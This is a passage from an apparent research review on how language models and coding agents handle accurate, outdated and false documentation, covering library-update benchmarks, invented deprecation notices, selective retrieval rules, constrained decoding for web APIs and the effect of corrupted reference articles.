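| Irrelevant documentation added | 78.8% | 58.0% |
| No practice | 69.6% | 43.7% |

Most of the benefit remained even with the worst documentation. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the rule that the model must carry out a task before it can learn from it, so a claim in the documentation does not enter the notes without evidence from the tools. But the comparison doesn't include a model that worked from the degraded documentation without practice, so it can't show how much harm the practice prevented. Results with irrelevant documentation also varied widely between the three runs on AppWorld, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

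More importantly, none of these conditions contained a false statement about the tools. The added text was accurate documentation for a different benchmark. Choi and colleagues leave deliberately misleading descriptions to future work. Practice would probably expose an invented parameter, because the call would fail, but it might miss a wrong unit, since the tool would return a believable number and nothing would lead the judging step to reject it.

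Another result from the same study suggests that models do not reliably discount bad guidance. When Choi and colleagues turned off both the feasibility check and the records that guided the choice of practice tasks, success on AppWorld fell to 47.8%, about 22 points below the rate without notes. Restoring only the check raised it to 78.2%. The unfiltered notes included lessons from impossible tasks and failed attempts, and the model evidently followed them even though it could have consulted the apps' documentation.

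### False descriptions and models of 2026

Chen and colleagues used models from 2024, and newer ones might detect more errors. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from 2026 on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. One benchmark covers professional work such as banking and law, and the other covers long tasks with many software tools. For each task, they altered one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedures, the information carried over from earlier steps or the tool descriptions. They removed necessary information, added irrelevant information or replaced correct information with errors.

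Every model did worse with altered inputs. The average relative loss was 22% on professional work and 26% on the tool tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol lost 6% and 13%, and Claude Opus 5 lost 16% and 12%. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average, but with only ten models, the relationship between capability and tolerance was not statistically significant. These averages combine false information with missing and irrelevant information, so they don't measure tolerance for errors alone. Among the five models with detailed results, incorrect written procedures reduced performance on professional work slightly more than any other alteration did.

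The results for one model, Hunyuan-3-High, are broken down by type of error in the tool documentation. Its success rate fell by 21.1 percentage points when a tool's description was rewritten, by 4.3 points when a fake tool was added, and by 5.3 points when a real one was removed. One rewritten description falsely restricted a tool for reading text files to certain file types. Xu and colleagues point out that a false description raises no error message, because the tool still works, whereas an agent can detect or get around a missing tool. The groups are very small. The 21.1-point drop is a net loss of four tasks out of 19, and the two smaller drops are a net loss of one task each.

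Xu and colleagues also read the complete records of 30 failed runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The runs covered 13 tasks that the model had solved with the original inputs. In 27 of the 30 runs, the model never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it into later steps. Because the sample includes only failures, it can't show how often the model noticed an error and recovered. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also had the largest loss of the ten models on professional work, at 47%, so the others may question their inputs more often.

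## The view that the larger problem is models ignoring correct documentation

On this view, the accuracy of the documents matters less than whether the model uses them. A team could correct every page in its knowledge base and still get outdated code, because a model may keep writing what it learned in training.

According to this view, a model may have seen the old form of a call in thousands of training files but the new form only once, on a documentation page in the prompt. Models should be most likely to keep using the old form in popular libraries, especially when the change is small, such as one new parameter in a familiar call. The 17-function experiment could hardly have detected this problem, because the models knew almost none of the functions.

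If this view is right, models should often fail even when the documentation is accurate, and the failed code should contain the old version of the function.

### Real changes to Python libraries

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested models on 270 changes to eight popular Python libraries, all released after December 2023. In 45 cases, the developers had removed a function or deprecated it (told users to stop using it) and recommended another. In 128, they had changed a function's name, parameters or return type, and in the other 97 they had added a new function. The 11 models, GPT-4o mini and ten open models from the DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-R1 families, were all trained on data from before December 2023.

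Each prompt asked for a short, complete program that showed how to use the updated function. One version of the prompt contained only a notice describing the change. The other added the official documentation, with the signature, parameters and usage notes. Ashik and colleagues used two measures:

adoption rate = programs that use the update at least partly ÷ all programs

executable rate = programs that run without error ÷ programs that use the update at least partly

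GPT-5 mini labeled whether each program adopted the update, and its labels matched human labels for 91.4% of a sample of 1,000 programs. The executable rate counts only programs labeled as adopting the update, because a program that does not adopt it may still run.

With the notice alone, the models averaged 74.64% adoption and 42.55% executability. Adding the documentation raised these rates to 92.87% and 66.36%. The product of the two rates is the share of all programs that both used the update and ran, which was about a third with the notice alone and about 60% with the documentation added.

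The table gives averages over the 11 models. The "self-check" columns add two further instructions to the full documentation, described below.

| Type of change | Adoption: notice | Adoption: with documentation | Adoption: with self-check | Executable: notice | Executable: with documentation | Executable: with self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed or deprecated | 59% | 95% | 99% | 46% | 77% | 79% |
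| Function modified | 77% | 87% | 88% | 44% | 58% | 68% |
| Function added | 88% | 97% | 98% | 38% | 64% | 75% |

When given documentation, models did worst on modified functions, as the view predicts. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar call conflicts most with what a model learned in training. But the low rates of executable code without documentation are weak evidence that models ignore new information, because a notice about a new function does not list its arguments and the model has to guess them.

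Larger models adopted more updates, but their code did not consistently run more often. For modified functions, documentation lowered GPT-4o mini's executable rate from 78% to 70%, and that of the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama from 42% to 14%.

### From `scipy.histogram` to `numpy.histogram`

One of the removed functions was `scipy.histogram`, which counts how many values fall into each of several intervals. According to the notice, SciPy no longer offered the function in its main namespace, and programmers should call `numpy.histogram` directly. The full prompt also contained the documentation for `numpy.histogram`. A correct program would include a line such as `counts, edges = np.histogram(data, bins=5)`.

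For this change, the kinds of failure that Ashik and colleagues describe would look like this:

| What the program contains | Kind of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `scipy.histogram(data, bins=5)` | Old function | Not adopted |
| Calls to both functions | Mixed use | Not adopted |
| A loop that counts the values by hand | Omission | Not adopted, although it may run |
| `np.histogram(data, normed=True)` | Wrong parameter | Adopted, but fails: NumPy has dropped `normed` |
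| `np.histogram(data).plot()` | Invented behaviour | Adopted, but fails: the result has no `plot` method |

This was probably one of the easier changes, because `numpy.histogram` is an old function that the models had already learned. The models made odder mistakes with new functions. When asked to demonstrate `numpy.unique_values`, which NumPy added in June 2024, GPT-4o mini called the older `np.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name.

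Ashik and colleagues classified the failures that remained with the best prompts. Of 2,970 programs, 195 did not adopt the update and 781 adopted it but did not run. Among the 195, 42.1% left out the update entirely, 16.4% used only the old function and 12.3% mixed old and new. Among the 781, 26.6% had wrong parameters and 16% assumed behaviour the function does not have. Another 47.9% failed for reasons unrelated to the update, mostly syntax errors.

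The old function therefore appeared in only about 56 of the failed programs, or 2% of all programs. Outdated training data may also explain some of the omissions and wrong parameters, but the classification does not separate old parameters from invented ones. One program failed because GPT-4o mini set an option of SciPy's `cubature` function to `genz-malek`, apparently a misspelling of the valid `genz-malik`. Many programs written with accurate documentation failed because of ordinary programming errors like this.

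Measuring the effect of a model's old knowledge requires comparing changed functions with similar ones that have no old version. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *NovelAPIBench*. They selected 1,670 tasks that each required a new or changed function and that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder had failed three times without documentation. With the signature and usage examples in the prompt, the model passed 71.4% of tasks on changed functions and 69.1% on new ones. If outdated knowledge were the main obstacle, the model should have done worse on the changed functions.

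When the model saw only examples, its pass rate was lower for changed functions (61.2%) than for new ones (68.5%). An example may not show what has changed about a familiar function, but the signature does. Documentation of a changed function should therefore include both the signature and examples.

### Checking the program against the documentation

For the self-check in their experiment, Ashik and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompting to tell the model to analyse the notice and documentation before writing any code, then self-reflection to tell it to review the finished program. For a removed function, the model had to confirm that the old function was absent, that the replacement had all its required parameters, that no argument was invented and that the code was valid Python. If any check failed, it had to write the program again.

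Together, these instructions raised the average executable rate from 66.4% to about 73.9%, a relative gain of 11.33%. Most of the gain came from self-reflection, and nearly all of it was on modified and new functions. Adoption barely changed because the documentation had already raised it above 90%.

The remedy depends on the documentation being right. The similar checklist that LeVine and colleagues tested backfired when the documentation was wrong.

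Retraining is another option. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) describes "unlearning" methods that train a model to stop using deprecated functions. Methods that only suppressed the old function also produced more calls that matched neither it nor its replacement. Adding a training objective that contrasted the old function with its replacement reduced these calls and increased use of the replacement. Even before retraining, the models seldom used deprecated functions when the surrounding code was up to date, as Wang and colleagues also found. A team would have to retrain the model after later changes, whereas self-reflection needs only a longer prompt.

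### Invented deprecation notices

The notices that Ashik and colleagues used were true, but in *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) told models about changes that had never happened. They asked three sizes of Llama 3 to solve short Python problems and recorded the functions and operators in each solution. Then they asked again, with a false notice about one of those functions or operators in the prompt.

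Suppose the first solution called `sorted`, which puts a list in order. One kind of notice claimed that Python had removed the function, and another claimed that an identical function, `new_sorted`, had replaced it. A third kind claimed that Python had removed an operator, such as the plus sign. The model followed a notice if its new solution avoided the old function or operator and, for a replacement, used the new name.

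| False notice | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | 5% | 16% | 17% |
| Function replaced | 2% | 9% | 26% |
| Operator removed | 5% | 8% | 11% |

In another 14% of its answers to the replacement notices, the largest model used both the old name and the new one.

Larger models followed the text they were given more often in coding tasks, but less often on questions about capital cities. After reading a plain statement of the wrong capital, the smallest model repeated it 48% of the time and the largest less than 1%. The larger models' knowledge of capitals was probably firmer, and in the coding tasks they may have been better at following an awkward instruction.

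These rates are far below the 75% adoption that Ashik and colleagues measured with a notice alone. The models and tasks differed, and Ashik and colleagues explicitly asked for the updated function. The notices by Bae and colleagues were also hard to believe. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes a similar disagreement in question answering to the quality of the evidence. Models kept their trained answer 47% of the time in an earlier experiment that replaced a name in a passage, but followed the passage 96% of the time in another that supplied a fluent passage supporting the false answer.

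An invented notice is false documentation. Python still has `sorted`, and a program that calls `new_sorted` stops with an error. Ashik and colleagues would count following a notice as success because their notices were true. A model that followed every notice would therefore have a perfect adoption rate in their experiment but be misled every time in the experiment with invented notices. Ignoring every notice would protect a model from false ones but also keep it from adopting real changes.

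A high adoption rate is therefore good only if the documents are reliable. To test whether a model can distinguish real updates from false ones, researchers would have to give it both and compare the adoption rates. The two studies have no model in common, so their results can't be compared this way.

The harm from following a false notice also varies. When the largest Llama model avoided a supposedly removed function, about four-fifths of its programs still solved the problem, because Python usually has another way to do the same thing. But a program that relies on an invented replacement can't run in real Python.

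### Detecting and steering the conflict inside a model

Bae and colleagues also looked for signs of the conflict in the models' activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the activations whether an answer relied on the model's own knowledge or on the conflicting statement. When trained and tested on code, the probe was right nearly 100% of the time in most layers. But only half of the prompts in the code data contained a conflict, so the probe may have detected the wording of the notices.

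A harder test trained the probe on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, then applied it to code. In most layers, its accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. In one of the 32 layers of the largest model it reached 80.65%, with 63% and 73% in the layers on either side. The largest model may therefore represent a conflict in a way partly independent of the subject, although picking the best layer makes the result look stronger than it is.

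Bae and colleagues calculated how activations differed on average between prompts with and without a conflict. They then steered the models by adding or subtracting part of this difference while the model was answering. With the probe trained on questions, steering the largest model towards its own knowledge in code tasks succeeded in 25% of the cases where it had not already relied on that knowledge. Steering towards the notice succeeded in 9%. Success here means that the answer followed the intended source, not that the program worked. An operator would also have to know which source was right before choosing a direction.

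### Changed NumPy documentation and a newer family of models

The models in these two studies are old by current standards. *Quantification du conflit entre mémoire paramétrique et mémoire contextuelle* (De Bosschere, Lyonnais and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer family, Qwen3.5, released in 2026. The experiment was adapted from ClashEval, an earlier benchmark of factual questions. The researchers used 159 NumPy problems and renamed every function in the library's documentation. One version added `_v2` to each name, so `np.mean` became `np.mean_v2`, and the other capitalized the first letter, as in `np.Mean`.

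The documentation either stated the renaming rule or only listed the new names, with or without their signatures. In every prompt, the researchers warned that code would not work unless it followed the new documentation. They ran each program both with a modified NumPy that enforced the new names and, after restoring any original names that had been changed, with ordinary NumPy. A model succeeded if at least one of ten attempts worked, which is a generous standard.

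| Condition | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NumPy | 67% | 74% | 81% |
| `_v2`, rule stated | 50% | 55% | 73% |
| `_v2`, names and signatures only | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Capital letter, rule stated | 37% | 47% | 68% |
| Capital letter, names and signatures only | 6% | 14% | 36% |

None of the models in the table adapted completely. When the new names used capital letters and the documentation did not state the rule, 23% of the largest model's answers worked only with ordinary NumPy because it had ignored the new names. These answers account for about half of its 45-point drop. When the documentation stated the rule, none of its answers worked only with ordinary NumPy. The remaining loss came from programs that worked with neither version, for example because they mixed the two naming styles.

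A short explanation of what has changed may therefore help more than a complete list of new signatures. De Bosschere and colleagues propose, but did not test, having one copy of the model read the new documentation and write such an explanation for a second copy, which then writes the code.

The renamings are artificial, which De Bosschere and colleagues expect made the models more likely to ignore them. Some runs were also incomplete, and the 36% figure comes from 90 of the 159 problems. Because the real NumPy has no function called `np.Mean`, success again meant following a false document. The researchers warn that training a model to be more receptive to its prompt would almost certainly make it produce corrupted code when the prompt contained adversarial text.

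### What the strongest models know about versions

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Most of the benchmark measures what models remember, so it can't show how often they disregard a document in the prompt, but it does show how much outdated knowledge they still have that could conflict with one. Even GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on stable ones. Both models' training data extended past the release of every version tested, so an early cutoff can't explain the gap. Cipollone and colleagues attribute it to less code having been written for recent versions.

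In one task, the models had to fill in a missing function call. Giving them a description of the function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but adding the library version produced no measurable improvement. When three of the models could reason before answering, adding the version raised accuracy on changed functions by 1.7 to 2.8 points. These results make it less likely that a programmer can get around an outdated page just by naming the version, which the pilots by Weng and colleagues had suggested was possible.

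These results don't show strong models rejecting correct documentation. The description helped every model, and in the experiments with recent news and outdated instruction files, newer models followed documents too readily. Ignoring a clearly stated update therefore seems to be mainly a problem with older and smaller models, although none of these studies gave the newest models correct documentation for a large set of real changes.

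Newer models can still underuse a library's features. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues told coding agents to read a library's documentation and write as little code of their own as possible. The agents used the libraries but often rewrote features the libraries already had. Their programs passed about the same share of tests with or without a library, so the main drawback was longer code. However, the researchers deliberately chose problems that an agent could solve without a library, and an agent working with a private service might not have that option.

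An agent may also never open the documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that Claude Code read or wrote documentation in 63% of 380 recorded sessions, and Codex in 37% of 43. Cipollone and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch tasks that stated the library version, and the model never searched. The prompt told it to output only the missing code, which may have discouraged searching. But a model that learned only the old form of a call also has no obvious reason to look it up.

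## The view that documentation should be retrieved only when the model needs it

Skipping retrieval can be the right choice, because any retrieved document may be off-topic, outdated or false, and it adds little when the model can already use the function correctly. On this view, a system should first check whether the model can answer from what it learned in training or from code in its context, and should retrieve documents only if it can't.

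The case for this is a matter of accounting:

change in pass rate = (share of tasks failed without documents × share of those that documents fix) − (share passed without documents × share of those that documents break)

If a model passes 94% of tasks unaided, perfect documents can raise its score by only six points, while bad ones can lower it by up to 94. For a model that passes 10%, the possible gain is 90 points and the possible loss is 10. Retrieval should therefore help with unfamiliar functions and code the model has not seen, and do nothing or cause harm elsewhere.

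### Rare and common cloud functions

In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) tested this with CloudAPIBench, 622 short Python tasks that use Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Each task stops just before a function call, with a comment describing what the call should do. The model's call counts as valid if it fits the right function's signature. Functions count as rare if they appear at most 10 times in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, and as common if they appear more than 100 times.

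Jain and colleagues used a retriever that returned one document per task, and set it to find the right one half of the time. The documents came from the official documentation, so the harm came from off-topic documents, not false ones. The table shows GPT-4o's share of valid calls with no documents, with retrieval for every task, and with selective retrieval.

| Functions | No documents | Always retrieve | Selective rule | Tasks on which the rule retrieved |
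|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 94% | 55% | 94% | 3% |
| In between | 79% | 53% | 82% | 9% |
| Rare | 39% | 48% | 55% | 51% |

With constant retrieval, GPT-4o scored close to 50% in all three groups, which is also how often the retriever found the right document. The model apparently used whatever document it received, even for functions it handled well without one. The prompt may have encouraged this by presenting the document as reference information for the task.

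With constant retrieval, StarCoder2-3B, a much smaller code model, gained 13 points over all tasks, whereas GPT-4o lost 15. StarCoder2-3B's share of valid calls rose from 12% to 46% on rare functions and fell from 84% to 67% on common ones. For common functions, it needed a retriever that was right more than 80% of the time to match its score without documents. A far less accurate retriever was enough for Qwen in the 17-function experiment, because the model had learned almost none of the functions.

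### The selective rule, step by step

The rule uses the model's first attempt to decide whether the model needs help. Suppose the task is to delete some files from Microsoft's cloud storage.

1. The model drafts a call without any documents, such as `client.delete_blobs(names)`.
2. A program looks up `delete_blobs` in an index of all the Amazon and Microsoft functions collected for the benchmark. If the name is missing, the model has probably invented it, and the program retrieves documents.
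3. If the name is there, the program takes the probability that the model gave to each token (word fragment) in the name and keeps the lowest. With probabilities of 0.97, 0.62 and 0.99, the lowest is 0.62.
4. If the lowest probability is under 0.8, as here, the program retrieves documents. Otherwise it keeps the draft.
5. After retrieval, the model writes the call again with the document in its prompt. The drafted name serves as the search query.

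The lowest probability is more sensitive than the average, which is 0.86 in this example, high enough that the draft would have been accepted. The rule ignores the arguments' probabilities because a low one may only mean that several choices would work.

The index check alone misses too many errors. With it, StarCoder2-3B wrote valid calls for 36% of the rare functions, down from 46% with constant retrieval, because it sometimes called a real but wrong function or gave the right function the wrong arguments. The probability check catches some of these errors. With both checks, all five models in the final test scored higher overall than with constant retrieval, and 7 to 16 points higher than with no retrieval. Jain and colleagues had chosen the threshold of 0.8 on the same tasks, though with a smaller model, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

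*Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2026) also advises against retrieving for every request, after finding that retrieved code could either improve or degrade results. It recommends falling back to no retrieval when the system is unsure that the retrieved material fits. This can conflict with the CloudAPIBench rule of retrieving when the model is unsure of its own answer. With a poorly documented private library, the system is unsure of both the material and its own answer, so the two rules lead to opposite actions.

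### Web services

A call to a web service consists of an endpoint, which is a web address plus a method such as GET or POST, and the arguments sent to it. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) tested 24 open models on 395 such calls to Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. The models wrote either the whole call or, given the correct endpoint, only the arguments.

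When the task was to write a whole call, documentation raised the average share of correct answers from 13% to 22%. When the endpoint was already given, documentation lowered the average from 26% by less than one percentage point, or about 3% in relative terms. The retriever did not cause this drop, since its top five results included the right endpoint for 95% of tasks.

Documentation reduced the number of answers with invented parameters, by 60% when the endpoint was given, but the models also added real parameters that the task did not need. Asana, for example, has a debugging option, `opt_pretty`, that makes responses easier for people to read. Every endpoint accepts it, so it appeared in every retrieved Asana document, and the models often used it. The test required an exact match with the reference request, so even this harmless addition counted as an error, and the loss might be even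 smaller in practice.

The effect also varied greatly between models. Documentation raised one small model's score on whole calls more than sixfold and reduced another's to zero. On 28 tasks from real projects, it made almost no difference on average. These tasks were common uses of popular services, and the models already got 47% of the whole calls right without documentation.

### Calls restricted by a specification

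Maninger and colleagues also tested a method that adds nothing to the prompt. Most web services have an OpenAPI specification, a file in a standard format that lists every endpoint, its parameters, their types and which are required. A program translates this file into patterns for valid calls. The system then restricts the model's calls to these patterns as it writes, a technique called constrained decoding.

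At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program sets the probability to zero for any token that could not continue a valid call, and the model chooses from the rest. After it chooses GET, it can choose only addresses that accept GET, and after it chooses an address, it can choose only that endpoint's parameters. It can't use a parameter twice or close the list before including all the required ones.

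The constraints removed undefined endpoints and parameters completely. The average share of correct answers rose to 28% for whole calls and 57% when the endpoint was given. These averages leave out models that produced no runnable code, so they don't all cover the same models. Adding retrieved documents to the constraints raised the average for whole calls by a further 43% in relative terms, but lowered the average for calls with a given endpoint by 14%. Documents again helped mainly with finding the endpoint.

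The guarantee covers only agreement with the specification, so any error in the specification carries over into the code. Suppose the delivery company offers `ship_cost` as a web service and its specification still lists `speed` instead of `express`. The program would then block `express` every time, even if the model would otherwise have written it. A model with the same error in a page in its prompt could still write `express`. Maninger and colleagues used working specifications and point out that specifications change independently of the code that calls the service. A team should therefore test the specification against the running service before using this method.

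### Uncertainty about the retrieved documents

A system can retrieve first and then discard doubtful results, instead of deciding whether to retrieve. *Beyond "What to Retrieve"* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) describes a system that gives every retrieved item an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. The item's rank depends on its similarity to the request, the expected usefulness of its source, and a factor of 1 − 0.5 × uncertainty. The system drops the lowest-ranked 30% of items from each source.

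The uncertainty score was a fair guide to which retrieved API functions a task did not need. In a random pair of one needed and one unneeded function, the unneeded one had the higher uncertainty about 74% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 79% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 50% for guessing. But the score only measures whether a function belongs to the task. It doesn't measure whether the function's description is true, and it can't reveal a needed function that the retriever missed. On 13 tasks, GPT-4o-mini received exactly the functions it needed, but three of its programs still failed.

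The gain in working code came from testing and repairing programs rather than from measuring uncertainty. On 32 tasks, the full uncertainty-based system raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 56% with plain retrieval to 78%. A simpler system that ignored uncertainty but tested each program and repaired failures also scored 78%. With Gemini, the simpler system did slightly better, at 84% against 78%. On ten tasks where the retrieved context was incomplete, the simpler system solved all ten with either model, while the full system solved four with GPT-4o-mini and eight with Gemini. Sah and colleagues suggest that the full system's filter had removed useful material. For teams that can run tests, testing seems a better use of effort than scoring uncertainty.

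### When the agent can read the code

Coding agents can usually read the source code, which should make descriptions of it redundant. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) found that good descriptions did not help agents fix software problems, although they had set out to show the opposite.

Arman and Molybog first looked for cases where a description helps. In one small program, a function decides whether a user may open a file by going through a list of rules and applying the first that matches. The intended policy instead gives rules priorities and lets a refusal override a permission of equal priority. This policy appears only in the description. When asked to add a function that follows it, a small Gemini model failed all three times without the description and succeeded every time with it. Two other programs built the same way gave the same result. A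 description that restated a readable 423-line file made no difference.

The same task shows that a document can describe the code accurately and still be unsuitable for the work at hand. OpenWiki, a tool that writes documentation for coding agents, correctly reported that the program applies its rules in order and ignores their priorities. The model failed all four attempts with that document, as it did with no documentation.

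In the next experiment, the agent had to rewrite one of eleven files from SymPy, a mathematics library, to fix a reported problem without seeing the source file. With the report alone, its files passed 8% of the tests on average. A basic description raised this to 21%, and a description written with an improved prompt raised it to 71%.

When the model could read the source code, the benefit disappeared. On 58 real problems, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 from the problem report alone, 29 with a description of about 80 words, and 30 with notes from related past tasks. These differences could easily be due to chance. Longer descriptions seemed to be worse. On 15 problems from the web framework Django, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nine with the report alone and four with a full-length description. Arman and Molybog observed that a complete description sometimes led the agent to rewrite a whole file when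 a small edit would have been enough. However, their test problems were well specified and seldom depended on unwritten intentions, and their first experiment had found documentation useful for problems that did.

### Documentation revised until the code works

In *Escaping Whack-a-Mole*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much better results with documentation written for models. Their system, DocSearch, has a model write code from the documentation alone, then tests the code. When a test fails, a model works out what was unclear and revises the documentation. DocSearch starts with the functions that other functions depend on, and keeps a revision only if everything that worked before still works.

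GPT-4o correctly rebuilt 91% of the functions, classes and methods in 20 Python modules from this documentation. The best competing method reached 58%, and two ordinary documentation generators reached 23% and 30%. The process also seems to correct errors. Five people rated documentation for 30 functions and other components before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and the average correctness rating rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5.

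Most of this agrees with Arman and Molybog, because the model could not see the original code. The disagreement comes from a translation test in which GPT-4o had to rewrite ten of the Python modules in Java. Documentation helped there even when the model could read the code. GPT-4o solved 41% of the components from the source code alone, 69% from the documentation alone and 79% with both.

The difference probably comes from the task. An agent that fixes a bug can keep most of the existing file, whereas a translator has to separate what the code does from the Python features it uses. The revised documentation also contained details that earlier attempts had got wrong, so it was more than a summary. However, Cheng and colleagues chose modules suited to translation, and a newer model than GPT-4o might need less help. If the code changes later, the documentation will still describe the old behaviour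 in the same detail.

Ordinary documentation is less valuable than either of these experiments might suggest. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* also tested the effect of docstrings, using its 400 real Python classes. The models had to write the code inside the methods from only their names, parameters and any docstrings. Full docstrings raised pass rates by 0.4% to 3.1% compared with no docstrings, and none of these differences was statistically significant. When there were no docstrings, retrieving two similar classes added an average of 3.6 points, but that gain was not significant for any single model either.

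This result doesn't fit the selective view well. The models couldn't read the original code, and half of the classes came from projects created after the models were trained, so documentation should have helped. A likely reason is that real docstrings leave out too much. One docstring in the benchmark mentions that a method adds a `subdomain` attribute to a request but omits how to extract the subdomain from the web address. Arman and Molybog found that success depended on how many of the necessary facts a description contained, and hardly at all on its length. The tests for the real classes also exercised only 59% of the branches, so they may have missed some of the benefit of documentation.

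### Confidence in outdated knowledge

The main objection to selective retrieval is that a model can be confident and out of date. It may give a high probability to a signature that has since changed. Ashik and colleagues found with real library updates that documentation is most necessary in such cases, but a rule that retrieves it only when the model's confidence is low would leave it out.

The CloudAPIBench rule offers partial protection. If a library has removed or renamed a function, the old name will be missing from an up-to-date index, and the program will retrieve documents however high the model's confidence is. But if only the arguments have changed, the name is still in the index and the model's confidence in it may be high. All 17 functions that Weng and colleagues tested had changed in this way, so the index check would have missed every one. With an outdated index, the check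 would also accept removed functions and flag new ones as nonexistent.

More recent systems also rely on the model's confidence. *In Line with Context* (2026) has a model draft code and calculates the draft's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to the model. If the perplexity is below 1.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 77% per token, the prompt includes an instruction to trust the draft and follow it closely. A draft with an obsolete call could easily score below 1.3 if the model learned that call well.

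Confidence can also be unreliable for other reasons. When Sah and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty to predict which of its programs would fail, the failed programs usually had lower uncertainty than the working ones. The same measure worked well for Gemini. The test had only ten tasks per model, but it suggests that a threshold chosen for one model may not be safe for another.

Ravuri (2026), in *RCL*, argues that a model can't report reliable confidence about private functions it has never seen. Ravuri instead proposes using the structure of the code to work out which functions a task depends on, and searching again if too many are missing from the retrieved text. In a pilot with nine requests, this reduced invented calls from ten to seven. The method still asks the model how familiar some functions look, which Ravuri acknowledges is partly circular. The method also counts a function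 as covered if its name appears in the retrieved text, so an outdated page would pass.

For library changes, a date would be a better signal than the model's confidence. The system could retrieve a function's documentation whenever the function has changed since the model's training cutoff. Liu and colleagues similarly recommend using documents to supply the API details that change, and training to improve how a model selects and applies them.

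When the knowledge base is outdated, selective retrieval protects the model from bad documents about functions it knows, but still retrieves them for unfamiliar functions, where the model is least able to spot their errors. According to Weng and colleagues, earlier work on selective retrieval had not controlled whether the retrieved code was old or current, so the size of this effect is unknown.

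## Which document errors do most harm, and when wrong documents are worse than none

The harm from a wrong document depends on what is wrong with it, how many other documents in the prompt are also wrong, and how well the model would have done without any documents. Most experiments that separate these factors use exam or factual questions, because researchers can easily replace a right answer with a wrong one. Experiments on code cover fewer kinds of error.

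### Four kinds of error in exam answers

The multiple-choice exam benchmark by Yang and colleagues compares four kinds of error, each at three levels of severity. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the errors into short reference articles that originally stated the right answers. All the versions went into one search index, and a filter limited each search to one kind and level of error. Five models answered 700 questions under 15 conditions, giving 52,500 answers.

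For a question about how long red blood cells live, with 120 days as option C, the altered articles would look roughly like this:

| Kind of error | Text of the article |
|---|---|
| Factual corruption | "The correct answer is B) 60 days." |
| Contradiction | "The correct answer is C) 120 days", then a sentence insisting on B |
| Numeric typo | "The correct answer is C) 1200 days." |
| Off-topic text | "The correct answer is C) 120 days", then two or three sentences about something else |

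The next table gives each model's accuracy, averaged over the three levels of severity. In the mixed condition, the search covered the whole index, and about 79% of the results were corrupted.

| Documents | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Clean | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
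| Factual corruption | 52.2% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| Contradiction | 51.0% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| Numeric typo | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
| Off-topic text | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Mixed | 82.4% | 95.0% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |

Corrupting facts in the documents lowered accuracy by 25 to 71 percentage points compared with clean documents, and every model then scored lower than it did with no documents. Off-topic text lowered accuracy by less than five points.

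The study's design accounts for part of this gap. The paper's main text describes the off-topic condition as replacing useful content with filler, but according to the appendix, Yang and colleagues added the filler and kept the right answer. The result therefore shows that models can ignore extra text beside a right answer, but not how they perform when the answer is missing.

The numeric typos did little harm for a similar reason. The article still gave the right letter, and only the letter counted. In code, the number itself often matters. If a page gives a time limit as 300 seconds instead of 30, the model copies the wrong number into the program.

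With factual corruption, severity made little difference. With contradictions, four of the five models did worst at the middle severity level. Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% there, compared with 55.7% when the false statement was hedged and 56.1% when it was blunt. But Haiku set the levels and no person checked them, so the lower scores may only reflect how Haiku wrote the middle versions.

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, found a similar ranking with real articles. Shah gave two small models a claim and an article about it, and damaged the article in several ways. At the milder of two damage levels, altering details in the most relevant sentences lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on English claims from 80% to 22%, while deleting those sentences lowered it only to 56%. On German claims, altering details lowered accuracy from 71% to 31%, while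 replacing sentences with unrelated ones lowered it to 67%.

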